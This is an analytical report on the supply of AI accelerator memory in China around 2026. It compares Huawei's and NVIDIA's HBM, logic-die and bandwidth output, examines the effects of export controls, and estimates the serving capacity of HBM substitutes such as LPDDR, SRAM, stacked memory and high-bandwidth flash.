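NVIDIA has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Huawei's share of output grows much more slowly than its share of HBM because NVIDIA gets more out of each gigabyte. The two companies' chips have about the same bandwidth per gigabyte in 2026, but Epoch AI expects NVIDIA's to have 2.9 times as much by 2028, along with 9 times as much arithmetic capacity per gigabyte.

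Huawei's 3.2% is very little next to NVIDIA. But the 2.8 million H100 equivalents it would add in a single year would have a combined memory bandwidth of 9.4 exabytes per second, about twice that of all the H20s in China. That bandwidth is more useful than the percentage for estimating how many people or agents China can serve, though the percentage better shows whether China can match American companies.

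Epoch AI offers only a rough scenario for 2030, in which all Chinese memory makers together process 2 million DRAM wafers per month and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce accelerators with the arithmetic capacity of 12 to 18 million H100s, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects from NVIDIA in 2028. The assumption is deliberately generous. Nomura reports that CXMT is aiming for about 600,000 DRAM wafers per month in 2030, and one estimate for the whole country is 1.4 million.

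Smuggling wouldn't close the gap either. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories, it would have only 11% of NVIDIA's arithmetic output. That much memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers the scenario implausible.

These projections all depend on CXMT's plans, which could change. CXMT has a strong commercial reason to make less HBM than Wang and colleagues expect. The projections also assume that HBM is what limits Huawei. Epoch AI notes that its figures become upper limits if Huawei runs short of logic dies or packaging capacity first.

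### Are logic dies the tighter limit?

Chinese accelerators also need logic dies, most of which have to come from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it has to expose each layer several times with older ones, which is slower and causes more defects. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three at TSMC for a similar process. Huawei also needs SMIC's wafers for its phones, and competes for them with Cambricon, which hopes to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026. Tom's Hardware concludes that SMIC's capacity and yields will determine how many chips Cambricon can make, with HBM as a further obstacle. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists advanced logic, HBM and packaging as severely constrained without singling out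 any of them.

Huawei's early production doesn't settle the question, because it didn't depend on SMIC alone. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, which kept production going through 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues expected the dies to run out by mid-2026.

A rough calculation suggests that SMIC can make enough dies for Huawei. To illustrate how yield depends on size, Epoch AI supposes that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. The same defect rate would give a yield of about 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 950 and 18% for the 665-square-millimetre dies in the 910C. A wafer would then provide about 50 working dies for the 950 or 14 for the 910C. If a fifth were lost in packaging, all 1.5 million Ascends would take about 11,000 wafers per month, even if none of the dies came from TSMC. Patel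 and colleagues expected SMIC to have an advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers per month in 2026. Huawei would need less than 40% of that even if only half as many dies worked.

China's actions also suggest that HBM is scarcer there than logic dies. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make dies for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs in 2025, well above the number of chips Huawei could finish with the HBM it had. In trade talks that year, China asked the United States to relax the controls on HBM but didn't ask for lithography machines or better access to TSMC. In 2026, Huawei put slower memory on 750,000 chips that use the same logic dies as its HBM version. It may have wanted some of these chips anyway, since prefill doesn't need much bandwidth, but it would have been less likely to use half of its logic dies on them if those dies were scarce.

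Prices are weaker evidence. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese chip designers raised their prices by 20% to 50% in September 2026 as memory became more expensive. But the price of all kinds of memory rose that year, so these increases don't show that HBM was scarcer than logic dies.

HBM was probably the tighter limit for Huawei in 2025 and 2026. For Cambricon, which has less influence over SMIC, the tighter limit could be either HBM or logic dies. Logic dies could also become the limit for Huawei by about 2028, because CXMT would by then supply much more HBM and Huawei would want more arithmetic capacity per gigabyte to keep up with NVIDIA. That added capacity would require more or larger dies from SMIC.

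### Did the controls speed up China's own production?

Critics of export controls often argue that the controls push China to build what it can no longer buy. CXMT's HBM is a good test of this argument because the company would earn more by making ordinary DRAM, which, according to Wang and colleagues, has much higher margins than CXMT's HBM and provides more than three times as many bits per wafer. CXMT had an operating margin of about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, earned almost entirely on ordinary DRAM. The plan for its stock market listing allocates 29.5 billion yuan to production lines and research without mentioning HBM.

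Even so, Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to use six times as many wafers for HBM at the end of 2026 as a year earlier. They attribute much of this growth to government pressure, which they expect to increase as long as Chinese accelerator makers can't get enough HBM. They also believe these companies would still choose foreign HBM3 or HBM3E if it were available. Without the controls, CXMT would have had fewer customers for its slow, expensive stacks, and the government would have had less reason to apply pressure. The ban on selling stacks therefore seems likely to have brought forward China's production of HBM, perhaps by a year or two, though nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

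Several things suggest a smaller effect. CXMT was stockpiling tools in 2024 before the rule existed, though partly because it expected one. The third round of China's national chip fund, which has invested $2 billion in CXMT, started in May 2024. Beijing had wanted a complete domestic chip industry for years and would probably have supported HBM anyway. The worldwide memory shortage would also have pushed Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers, since they would have had to outbid NVIDIA for Korean stacks.

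The controls have probably made China more self-sufficient in HBM but left it with less HBM overall, despite CXMT's faster start. In the four weeks before the deadline, Samsung alone shipped more than four times as many stacks to China as Chinese factories are likely to make in 2026. Samsung couldn't have kept up that pace, and most of its output now has other buyers, but even a small part of Korean production would add a lot to the supply China gets from CXMT.

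The ban on HBM stacks encourages Chinese production, while the equipment controls slow it down. The equipment controls have had little visible effect so far, though, because CXMT bought tools in advance and can still get others from Japan. If its stock of tools runs out in 2027, it will need new machines just as Wang and colleagues expect it to nearly double its HBM capacity within a year.

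## Inference hardware with little or no high-bandwidth memory

China can make logic dies and ordinary memory in much larger quantities than HBM, so its chip designers have been looking for ways to serve models without HBM. Huawei's current accelerator, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions that use the same logic dies but different memory.

### Huawei's two versions of the Ascend 950

Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech he gave as Huawei's rotating chairman, announced the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode.

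| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Prefill and recommendation systems | Decode and training |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 128 | 144 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes/s) | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Planned launch | First quarter of 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2026 |

The 950PR and 950DT both have about half the H100's arithmetic rate. The 950DT has slightly more memory bandwidth than the H100, while the 950PR has about half the H100's bandwidth.

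That bandwidth is plenty for prefill. A 950PR takes about 0.56 seconds to process the 4,000-token prompt from the earlier example, twice as long as an H100, and reading the weights in that time uses less than a tenth of its bandwidth. It can therefore also do some decoding, though slowly.

Huawei calls both kinds of memory HBM. Xu described the 950PR's memory, HiBL 1.0, as a low-cost version that Huawei designed itself, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* also described it as in-house HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops. A purported image of the 950PR shows large memory modules that sit too far from the logic dies for HBM's short wires. The chip also went into mass production in early 2026, when CXMT was making very little HBM but a lot of LPDDR. The older 910C has the same 128 gigabytes of memory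 but twice the bandwidth.

Standard LPDDR doesn't quite match the 950PR's specifications either. Eight of the 16-gigabyte LPDDR5 modules that Ma and Patterson list would have the right capacity but only about 410 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, a quarter of the 950PR's. Huawei must have used faster memory or more modules of smaller capacity. Epoch AI also thinks CXMT may have designed a custom memory for Huawei, since Huawei would have had little reason to follow an industry standard if it had only one supplier.

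Xu attributed the split to the different needs of prefill and decode, and said that longer contexts take more arithmetic before the first token appears. Epoch AI adds that Huawei could use plentiful memory for prefill and save its scarce HBM for decode, a reason Xu didn't mention. The launch dates fit this, since the 950DT came out later, when CXMT was expanding its HBM production.

Both versions are now on the market, though the 950DT arrived only recently. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gives launch dates of 30 September for customers in China and 30 November for the rest of the world. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that the first 950DT cluster began operating in mid-November, serves foreign customers, and cost about $150 million. That sum would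 buy at most 7,500 chips at the $20,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes.

Huawei plans to reverse the order for the next generation. According to *2026华为全联接大会* (杨, 2026), the 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR is due in the third quarter. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists the 960DT with 288 gigabytes of memory and 9.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Eight good HBM3E stacks would provide that, but CXMT has only just begun to mass-produce them, so early supplies of the 960DT will probably be small. Huawei evidently doesn't see slower memory as a long-term replacement for HBM in decode.

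### What slower memory costs

The eight-H100 server from the earlier example held 424 sessions of 8,192 tokens, which together with the weights filled 640 gigabytes. To give each user a certain speed, the chips have to read all of that once per token:

*number of chips = speed per user × (weights + caches) ÷ bandwidth of one chip*

The chips also need enough memory to hold the 640 gigabytes. The table gives the larger of the two numbers for several accelerators. The last two use graphics memory.

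| Accelerator | Chips for 40 tokens/s per user | Chips for 20 tokens/s per user | Chips for 10 tokens/s per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Ascend 950PR | 16 | 8 | 5 |
| NVIDIA RTX PRO 5500 | 19 | 10 | 8 |
| NVIDIA L4 | 86 | 43 | 27 |

At 40 tokens per second, an operator needs more than twice as many 950PRs as 950DTs. At 10 tokens per second, the operator needs the same number of either chip, because memory capacity sets the number and the 950DT's extra bandwidth goes unused. Slower memory therefore matters little for overnight jobs but a lot for agents that need fast responses.

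The formula leaves out the time that chips spend exchanging data, which grows as an operator divides a model among more of them. Sixteen 950PRs with fast links could plausibly come close to these figures, but eighty-six L4s could not, because they have no fast links to each other.

There is also a limit to how much adding chips can speed up responses for a single user. One 950PR can read 70 gigabytes of weights 23 times per second, compared with 48 for an H100. Two 950PRs could in theory roughly match the H100, but adding chips doesn't reduce the delays in passing data between them.

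### LPDDR and graphics memory

Ma and Patterson compare several types of memory using rough figures. The LPDDR5, DDR5 and HBM4 in the comparison all run at the same speed per line.

| Memory | Capacity (gigabytes) | Bandwidth (gigabytes/s) | Power (watts) | Bandwidth per watt (gigabytes/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 stack | 48 | 1,638 | 40 | 41 |
| LPDDR5 module | 16 | 51 | 3 | 17 |
| DDR5 module | 64 | 51 | 12 | 4 |
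| High-bandwidth flash stack | 512 | 1,638 (reading only) | Under 80 | Over 20 |

Matching the 950DT's 4 terabytes per second would take 78 of these LPDDR5 modules, which would draw about 235 watts, compared with about 100 watts for HBM4. The modules would hold over 1,200 gigabytes, far more than one chip could read quickly. Wiring is also an obstacle, because LPDDR has fewer data lines per module and needs much more space around the processor.

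Most products with LPDDR have much less bandwidth than the 950PR. Yuan and Long list NVIDIA's RTX Spark, a chip for laptops and small desktops, with 128 gigabytes of memory and about 300 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. It could run the 70-billion-weight model for one user at no more than 4 tokens per second. Apple's Mac Studio desktop, at 819 gigabytes per second, could reach about 12.

Graphics memory (GDDR) is faster per module than LPDDR. Epoch AI compares the 950PR to NVIDIA's RTX Pro 6000, which has the same 4-bit arithmetic rate and gets 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth from GDDR7. Epoch suggests that American developers may already use that card for prefill. But a Chinese designer would have to import GDDR7, which comes from the three big HBM makers. LPDDR is the easier choice for China because, by early 2026, CXMT was making enough of it for hundreds of thousands of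 950PRs.

### A decode chip with more memory and less bandwidth

Yuan and Long argued in July 2026 for going further and building chips only for decode, with little computing power, a lot of ordinary memory, and no more bandwidth than a user needs. Their example is the HTX-301 from the Taiwanese company Skymizer. Each chip performs only 3.68 trillion 16-bit operations per second and reads 102 gigabytes per second from DDR5. It uses 28-nanometre logic, an old process that Chinese factories can also run.

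Skymizer sells the chips on cards. A card with four chips and 128 gigabytes of memory draws 164 watts and costs about $7,000. Four of these cards in one server can hold DeepSeek-R1, which takes up about 400 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight.

| System | Users | Tokens per second for each user | Purchase price | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One card with eight chips | 1 | About 16 | $19,000 | $20 |
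| Server with four cards of four chips | 2 | 20.3 | $28,000 | $12 |
| Eight such servers | 16 | 20.3 | $224,000 | $12 |
| Server with eight H100s | 16 | 17 | $350,000 | $21 |
| 96 H100s | Thousands | – | About $4 million | $0.26 |

The costs per token assume that the hardware runs continuously for two years and that electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour.

The HTX-301's low purchase price is better supported than its saving per token. Yuan and Long rely on Skymizer for the HTX-301's prices and capabilities. The rated speed corresponds to about 36% of the cards' peak bandwidth, which is realistic. But the H100 server in the comparison is unusually slow. For 16 users, it would read at most about 170 gigabytes per step, which would take 6 milliseconds at full bandwidth, but each step takes nearly 60 in the comparison. If the server also reached 36% of its peak bandwidth, each user would get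 about 57 tokens per second, and a million tokens would cost around $6, half as much as on the HTX-301.

The HTX-301 would therefore suit a hospital or government office that wants to run a large model privately for a few people, but it's a poor way to serve a country. In the day of traffic that DeepSeek published, about 1,050 H800s generated 168 billion tokens. Producing that many in a day at the HTX-301's rated speed would take 48,000 servers with a total of 766,000 chips, at a cost of $1.3 billion. Larger batches would reduce the number of servers but make each user's responses even slower.

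### Keeping the model in on-chip memory

A logic die can also hold weights in SRAM, fast memory made from the same transistors as its arithmetic units. SRAM needs no separate memory chips and has so much bandwidth that even a single user can keep the arithmetic units busy. Tschand and colleagues put the compute-bound threshold of a recent SRAM chip at 8.2 operations per byte, compared with 758 for NVIDIA's Rubin.

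SRAM takes up a lot of silicon, though. Yuan and Long list 230 megabytes of SRAM for a chip from the American company Groq and 44 gigabytes for one from Cerebras, which makes each processor from a whole wafer. Holding DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits would take about 1,700 Groq chips or nine Cerebras wafers, with almost no room left for users' caches. Ma and Patterson report that both companies later had to add external memory because language models became too large for their chips.

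If SMIC made 1,700 such chips, each as large as one of the 910C's logic dies, one copy of the model would take about 120 wafers at the earlier estimate of 14 good dies per wafer. Three 950DTs can hold the same model with six smaller logic dies, which take up about an eighth of a wafer. The SRAM chips would produce far more tokens than the three 950DTs, but only if they had memory for enough users. Using SRAM thus avoids the need for HBM but requires many logic wafers, which China also has difficulty making.

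Smaller caches make inference on hardware with little or no high-bandwidth memory somewhat more practical. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs about 7 megabytes for the long-range cache of an 8,192-token session, so one Groq chip could hold about 30 such caches. The model's main weights would still fill 1,200 chips at 4 bits per weight.

Current designs combine SRAM with HBM. Tschand and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, model a system in which Rubin GPUs hold the growing caches and SRAM chips hold the weights and the parts of attention that need a fixed amount of memory. For three recent models, the system gives each user 1.2 to 1.5 times the speed that GPUs alone can reach on the same power. The SRAM chips can't run all of decode, because the largest caches considered for GLM-5.2 would need more than 3 terabytes per chip. A country with some HBM could use SRAM to make its GPUs more productive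 for users who want fast responses, but it would still need HBM or another large memory for long contexts.

### Memory stacked on the processor

HBM connects to the logic die only along the die's edges. Doubling the length of each side quadruples the die's area but only doubles its perimeter, so the room for arithmetic grows faster than the room for memory connections. Memory stacked directly on top of the die can connect across its whole area, so bandwidth can grow as fast as arithmetic.

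Ma and Patterson describe two ways to combine logic and memory in a stack. The first puts arithmetic units into the base die of an HBM stack, which leaves the bandwidth unchanged but cuts power by a factor of two to three. The second uses a new kind of stack with more connections, which provides more bandwidth than HBM. They estimate that memory with nearby logic has two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt. Heat is harder to remove from a stack, but decode needs so little arithmetic that the logic can run slowly and stay cool.

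This approach suits China better than most. The densest connections require hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads directly without solder. Epoch AI points out that YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, already uses hybrid bonding in its products, and that US export controls don't cover most of the tools for it. The controls do cover tools for filling the vertical channels. The Dutch company Besi, a leading supplier of hybrid bonding machines, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from 27% in the first half.

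Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that Huawei already sells a phone with a stacked processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro. This doesn't prove that Huawei can make a stacked Ascend accelerator, because a phone chip is small and draws perhaps 10 watts, while an accelerator draws hundreds. Epoch AI doesn't expect the first Ascend with stacked logic until 2030.

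Huawei is also developing its own HBM. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) describes a design that Huawei will present at a conference in February 2027. The stack has 4,096 data lines, twice as many as HBM4, and five layers that Huawei joins by bonding whole wafers. The extra lines can make up for slow memory, since even at 3.6 gigabits per second per line, the speed of HBM2E from 2019, the stack would move 1.8 terabytes per second, almost as much as standard HBM4.

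Bonding whole wafers makes a high yield difficult because the manufacturer can't pick out the good dies first. If 70% of the dies on each wafer worked, only 17% of five-layer stacks would be free of faulty dies. At the 35% estimated for CXMT's HBM3 dies, the share would be about 0.5%, though spare circuits can repair some faults. Even if a design described in a conference paper works, a factory may not be able to make it in volume.

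Smaller companies are further from large-scale production. The Chinese firm DFSX is developing stacked memory to avoid the limits on HBM, according to Mujtaba (2026) in *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech*. Investors have been funding similar start-ups, although 雷峰网's *都叫3D芯片，为什么是三门不同的生意？* says investors don't yet have a standard for judging them. Taiwan's PieceMakers, which is aiming at small devices rather than data centres, expects to ship DRAM bonded to processors in 2027, according to Downing (2026) in *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM*.

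### High-bandwidth flash

Flash, the storage in phones and solid-state drives, holds far more data per chip than DRAM. High-bandwidth flash stacks flash dies the way HBM stacks DRAM dies. *ThAME* (Dhingra, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports that SanDisk and SK hynix have jointly defined a standard with up to 512 gigabytes per stack. Ma and Patterson estimate that such a stack could read data as fast as the HBM4 stack in their comparison while holding more than ten times as much.

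That would help most with large mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights would fit in three stacks instead of 18 H100s. The model uses 104 billion weights per token, or 52 gigabytes at 4 bits, and three stacks could read that in about 11 milliseconds. One user could therefore get up to about 90 tokens per second.

Flash can't hold the caches of active sessions, however, because repeated writes wear it out. The eight-H100 server in the earlier example adds 2.9 gigabytes of cache per second, enough to fill eight flash stacks in 23 minutes and overwrite them about 60 times a day. Dense flash typically lasts a few thousand writes, so the stacks would wear out within months. Each read also takes microseconds, at least ten times as long as from DRAM, and returns 4,096 bytes, so small scattered reads waste bandwidth.

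A chip with high-bandwidth flash still needs some HBM or other DRAM. SK hynix has designed a system that combines the flash with HBM, and reports up to 2.69 times the throughput per watt of HBM alone. Dhingra and colleagues say the industry is only beginning to explore the technology. YMTC's experience with flash and hybrid bonding gives China a good starting point, but making fast stacks for accelerators would be a new business for the company.

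### The 2026 memory shortage

Prices of all memory and storage surged in 2026, so the substitutes for HBM became more expensive too. Yuan and Long put DDR5 at about $20 per gigabyte. That is more than the $15 Epoch AI assumes for smuggled HBM, a figure it calls very conservative. At $20 per gigabyte, memory makes up more than half the parts cost of the eight-chip HTX-301 card.

The shortage has also changed what companies offer. Apple stopped selling the Mac Studio with 128, 256 or 512 gigabytes of memory. The maximum is now 96 gigabytes, which is too little for the largest open models. Epoch AI cites reports that NVIDIA, which had planned 1 terabyte of memory for its Rubin Ultra accelerator, is considering versions with as little as 192 gigabytes. Ma and Patterson expect ordinary memory to become cheaper again relative to HBM in the long run.

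Because of the shortage, Huawei has to compete with phone and computer makers for CXMT's ordinary memory. The 750,000 950PRs expected in 2026 need 96 petabytes of it, which would cost $1.9 billion at the DDR5 price. CXMT can earn a high margin on this memory from any customer, so Huawei can no longer get a cheap supply just by avoiding HBM.

Making memory for the 950PR may still be a good use of CXMT's factories, which get over three times as many bits from a wafer of ordinary DRAM as from a wafer of HBM. The 950PR has 12.5 gigabytes per second of bandwidth for each gigabyte of memory, and the 950DT has 28. If the 950PR's memory takes no more silicon per bit than ordinary DRAM, a wafer of it supplies at least as much total bandwidth as a wafer of HBM, with three times the capacity. But Huawei needs 2.5 950PRs to match the bandwidth of one 950DT, and therefore 2.5 times as many logic dies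 from SMIC.

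## Which control reduces serving capacity more: memory or arithmetic

In most decoding, a cut in memory reduces output far more than an equal cut in arithmetic does. Long prompts narrow the difference and can reverse it, as can the newest models with very small KV caches. For a country that builds its own accelerators, the result also depends on which part its chipmakers run out of first.

### Halving memory or arithmetic in one server

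The eight-H100 server from the earlier example generates about 17,750 tokens per second when every session has 8,192 tokens of context. Suppose each chip lost half of its memory and half of its bandwidth:

*sessions: (320 − 70) ÷ 1.34 = about 186*

*time per step: 320 gigabytes ÷ 13.4 terabytes per second = about 24 milliseconds*

*output: 186 tokens ÷ 24 milliseconds = about 7,790 tokens per second*

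Output falls by more than half (56%) because the weights still take up 70 gigabytes, which leaves only 44% as much room for caches.

If the chips kept their memory but lost half their arithmetic rate, the arithmetic for each step would take about 8 milliseconds instead of 4. Reading the memory would still take 24, so output wouldn't change. The arithmetic rate could fall by about 80% before decode slowed, and NVIDIA cut it only slightly more than that in the H20.

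Prompts change the comparison if the same chips process them. At peak rates, the server spends about 56 microseconds on each output token and 8.8 on each prompt token that isn't already in a cache. Halving the memory adds 72 microseconds per output token, and halving the arithmetic adds 8.8 per uncached prompt token. The two cuts reduce capacity equally at about 8 uncached prompt tokens per output token, and above that ratio halving the arithmetic reduces it more.

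| Uncached prompt tokens per output token | Full server (output tokens/s) | Half the memory and bandwidth | Half the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,750 | 7,790 (−56%) | 17,750 (no change) |
| 1.6, as in DeepSeek's 2025 traffic | 14,200 | 7,020 (−51%) | 11,800 (−17%) |
| 8 | 7,870 | 5,020 (−36%) | 5,060 (−36%) |
| 20 | 4,290 | 3,280 (−24%) | 2,440 (−43%) |

The break-even ratio of prompt tokens to output tokens rises with context length, from about 1.6 at 2,048 tokens to about 25 at 32,768. At the shorter length, so many users fit in memory that halving arithmetic throughput also slows decode.

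Real systems run well below peak rates, and DeepSeek's published speeds suggest a lower break-even point. Its eight-chip servers took about 31 microseconds per uncached prompt token and 68 per output token. If halving the arithmetic doubled the prompt time and halving the memory doubled the output time, the two cuts would reduce output equally at about 2.2 uncached prompt tokens per output token. DeepSeek's ratio was 1.6, so the memory cut would have reduced its output by 37% and the arithmetic cut by 30%. This estimate is crude because network delays, which neither cut would lengthen, take up much of the time in both phases.

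The result is different for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, even without prompts. At 4 bits per weight, its main weights take up 276 gigabytes of the server's memory, and an 8,192-token session needs only about 7 megabytes of cache. If each user gets 42 tokens per second, arithmetic limits the full server to about 11,800 users, whose caches take up 86 gigabytes. Halving the arithmetic would lower the limit to 5,900 users and halving the memory would lower it to 6,000, so either cut would reduce output by about half.

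That calculation assumes thousands of simultaneous users on eight chips, which only a large provider has. With 500 users, the arithmetic takes 1 millisecond per step and reading the weights takes 10, so bandwidth is the limit again. But large providers serve most of the traffic, and their traffic may be moving towards long prompts. Huxiu's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026) describes V4.1-Flash as a natural fit for coding agents, which read far more than they write. A provider running this kind of model for coding agents would lose more serving capacity from a cut in arithmetic than from a cut in memory bandwidth.

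### A shortage of stacks means fewer chips

A chipmaker with too few memory stacks would rarely build accelerators like the half-empty H100s in the example, though they are useful for comparing memory and arithmetic. If it had enough logic dies for a million accelerators with eight stacks each but could get only 4 million stacks, it could finish 500,000 full accelerators or a million with four stacks each.

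Both choices provide the same total memory and bandwidth. Sixteen half-equipped chips working together could generate about as many tokens as eight full ones, but they would need twice as many logic dies, packages and network connections, and more power. So the chipmaker will normally give 500,000 chips their full memory and leave the other dies unused.

The country then loses half of both its decode and prefill capacity, since unused dies do no arithmetic. A shortage that halves the supply of stacks therefore reduces serving capacity by about 50% at every ratio in the table. A shortage of logic dies has the same effect but leaves stacks unused instead. A limit on the arithmetic of imported chips works differently, because the chips can arrive with all of their memory, as the H20 did.

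Huawei has found ways to reduce this loss. It is using slower memory on half of its 2026 chips, and it also seems to be saving HBM on the 950DT. It announced that chip with 144 gigabytes, but Epoch AI expects the units made in 2026 to have 96 gigabytes, in four stacks of eight layers instead of twelve. Huawei lists a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second for both versions, so the smaller one has a third less memory but the same bandwidth.

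Huawei also uses parts that fall short of their specifications. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe many variants of the Ascend 950 with different core counts and memory stack heights. NVIDIA sorts only its logic dies by quality, while Huawei also sorts memory and pairs weaker dies with weaker memory. This yields more chips from a limited supply, though some are slower than the official figures indicate.

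### Huawei's output in 2026 compared with NVIDIA's

The 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 would have a combined memory bandwidth of about 3.9 exabytes per second. Epoch AI estimates 5.9 million chips for NVIDIA, mainly Blackwell Ultra, which has a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, and Rubin, which has more than twice that. If every NVIDIA chip had only 8 terabytes per second, NVIDIA's total would be 47 exabytes per second and Huawei would have 8% of the two companies' combined bandwidth, so its true share is probably lower.

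Epoch AI puts NVIDIA's output of memory bandwidth at 71 times Huawei's, counting only the Huawei chips that use Chinese HBM. Those 240,000 chips have a combined bandwidth of just under 1 exabyte per second, which implies about 68 exabytes per second for NVIDIA.

| Measure of 2026 output | Huawei | NVIDIA | Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% |
| Arithmetic (H100 equivalents) | 0.88 million | 23 million | 3.8% |
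| Bandwidth, with 8 terabytes/s per NVIDIA chip (exabytes/s) | 3.9 | 47 | 8% |
| Bandwidth, with NVIDIA's total from the 71-fold gap (exabytes/s) | 3.9 | 68 | 6% |
| Bandwidth, counting only Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM (exabytes/s) | 1.0 | 68 | 1.4% |

These figures cover one year's production by two companies, at rated speeds. They leave out older chips, imports, and other designers such as Cambricon and Google. Huawei's total includes an uncertain number of chips with smuggled memory. Its less mature software probably widens the gap in practice.

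For decode, bandwidth is a bigger problem for China than arithmetic, even though Huawei is further behind NVIDIA in arithmetic than in bandwidth. Huawei's 2026 chips can together perform about 450 8-bit operations for each byte they read, while decode in the eight-H100 example needs about 107. Huawei therefore has about four times as much arithmetic as that work can use, and NVIDIA has even more to spare.

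With enough HBM to give all 750,000 950PRs the bandwidth of a 950DT, Huawei could have raised the total memory bandwidth of its output by 1.8 exabytes per second, or 47%, with no extra logic dies. That would have taken 3 million HBM stacks before packaging losses, less than half of what Samsung shipped to China in the last four weeks before the deadline. Serving capacity would have risen by less than 47%, because operators want some of those chips for prefill, but 47% more arithmetic throughput on the same chips would have added almost nothing to decode capacity.

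### Signs that Chinese providers are short of capacity

Demand in China has grown very fast. The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao model passed 180 trillion tokens per day in June, and that Alibaba Cloud's token revenue had grown more than 15-fold since January. If Doubao ran as efficiently as DeepSeek's system did in February 2025, that traffic would occupy about 420,000 H800s.

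Conversations have also become longer. Li Boxun, the chief technology officer of the computing company Infinigence AI, told the newspaper that the average exchange grew to about 10,000 tokens with reasoning models and passed 50,000 this year. If all those tokens stay in the context, the growth from 10,000 to 50,000 cuts the eight-H100 server's output from about 14,500 to 2,900 tokens per second.

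Several providers have had to turn users away. After releasing its GLM 4.7 model in December 2025, the Chinese company Zhipu limited new sign-ups for its coding service to 20% of the earlier daily number, according to an Asia Society essay defending export controls. The essay also mentions frequently degraded service at DeepSeek.

In July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within days of launching Kimi K3. It said that demand over 48 hours had nearly reached its capacity, and that it would reopen subscriptions in batches. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) connects the pause to China's difficulties with AI chips. In ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, agreed that Moonshot didn't have enough chips for the surge, but thought the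 main reason for the pause was that it hadn't expected so many users. Kimi K3 is also unusually expensive to run.

Prices are harder to interpret. *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that DeepSeek decided to charge double during peak hours, and *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* (Moon, 2026) reports a much larger increase in August. DeepSeek may simply want more profit. *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) describes Chinese developers as giving up a price war to earn better returns on their investments. Peak pricing is better evidence of a shortage than a general increase is, because it encourages customers to move work to hours when chips are idle.

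The cost of completing a task hasn't risen everywhere. Huxiu reports that an October update to V4.1-Flash cut the cost of a typical agent task from 3.3 yuan to 1.3, with no change in the price of cached tokens, so better models can make up for some of the missing hardware.

DeepSeek was still short of capacity in November. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) describes three new restrictions:

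- Free users have a daily quota, which some reached in under two hours.
- A single input can contain only about 40,000 characters.
- Users can't continue a long conversation after seven days without activity, and some lost access after three.

Only some of these restrictions look like signs of a shortage of fast memory. Limiting input length saves both arithmetic in prefill and space in the cache. Closing old conversations saves little HBM, because a server would already have moved an idle cache to cheaper storage or deleted it. If the server has deleted the cache, continuing the conversation means running prefill on its whole history, which mostly takes arithmetic. The restrictions suggest that DeepSeek lacks accelerators in general. Shan and Patel reached a similar conclusion in October, writing that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

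### Is memory the cause?

The best evidence that memory is the tighter constraint is that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM, according to a report by The Information summarised in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). Huawei also told some customers that its next flagship, the 960DT, would run largely on memory from Samsung and SK hynix, which can't legally sell it to China. Huawei presumably has more logic dies than memory to go with them.

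In the same report, a broker in Shenzhen said the price of an HBM3E unit in China had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. The report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, so the price may not be typical, but it is consistent with the large mark-up that Reuters reported.

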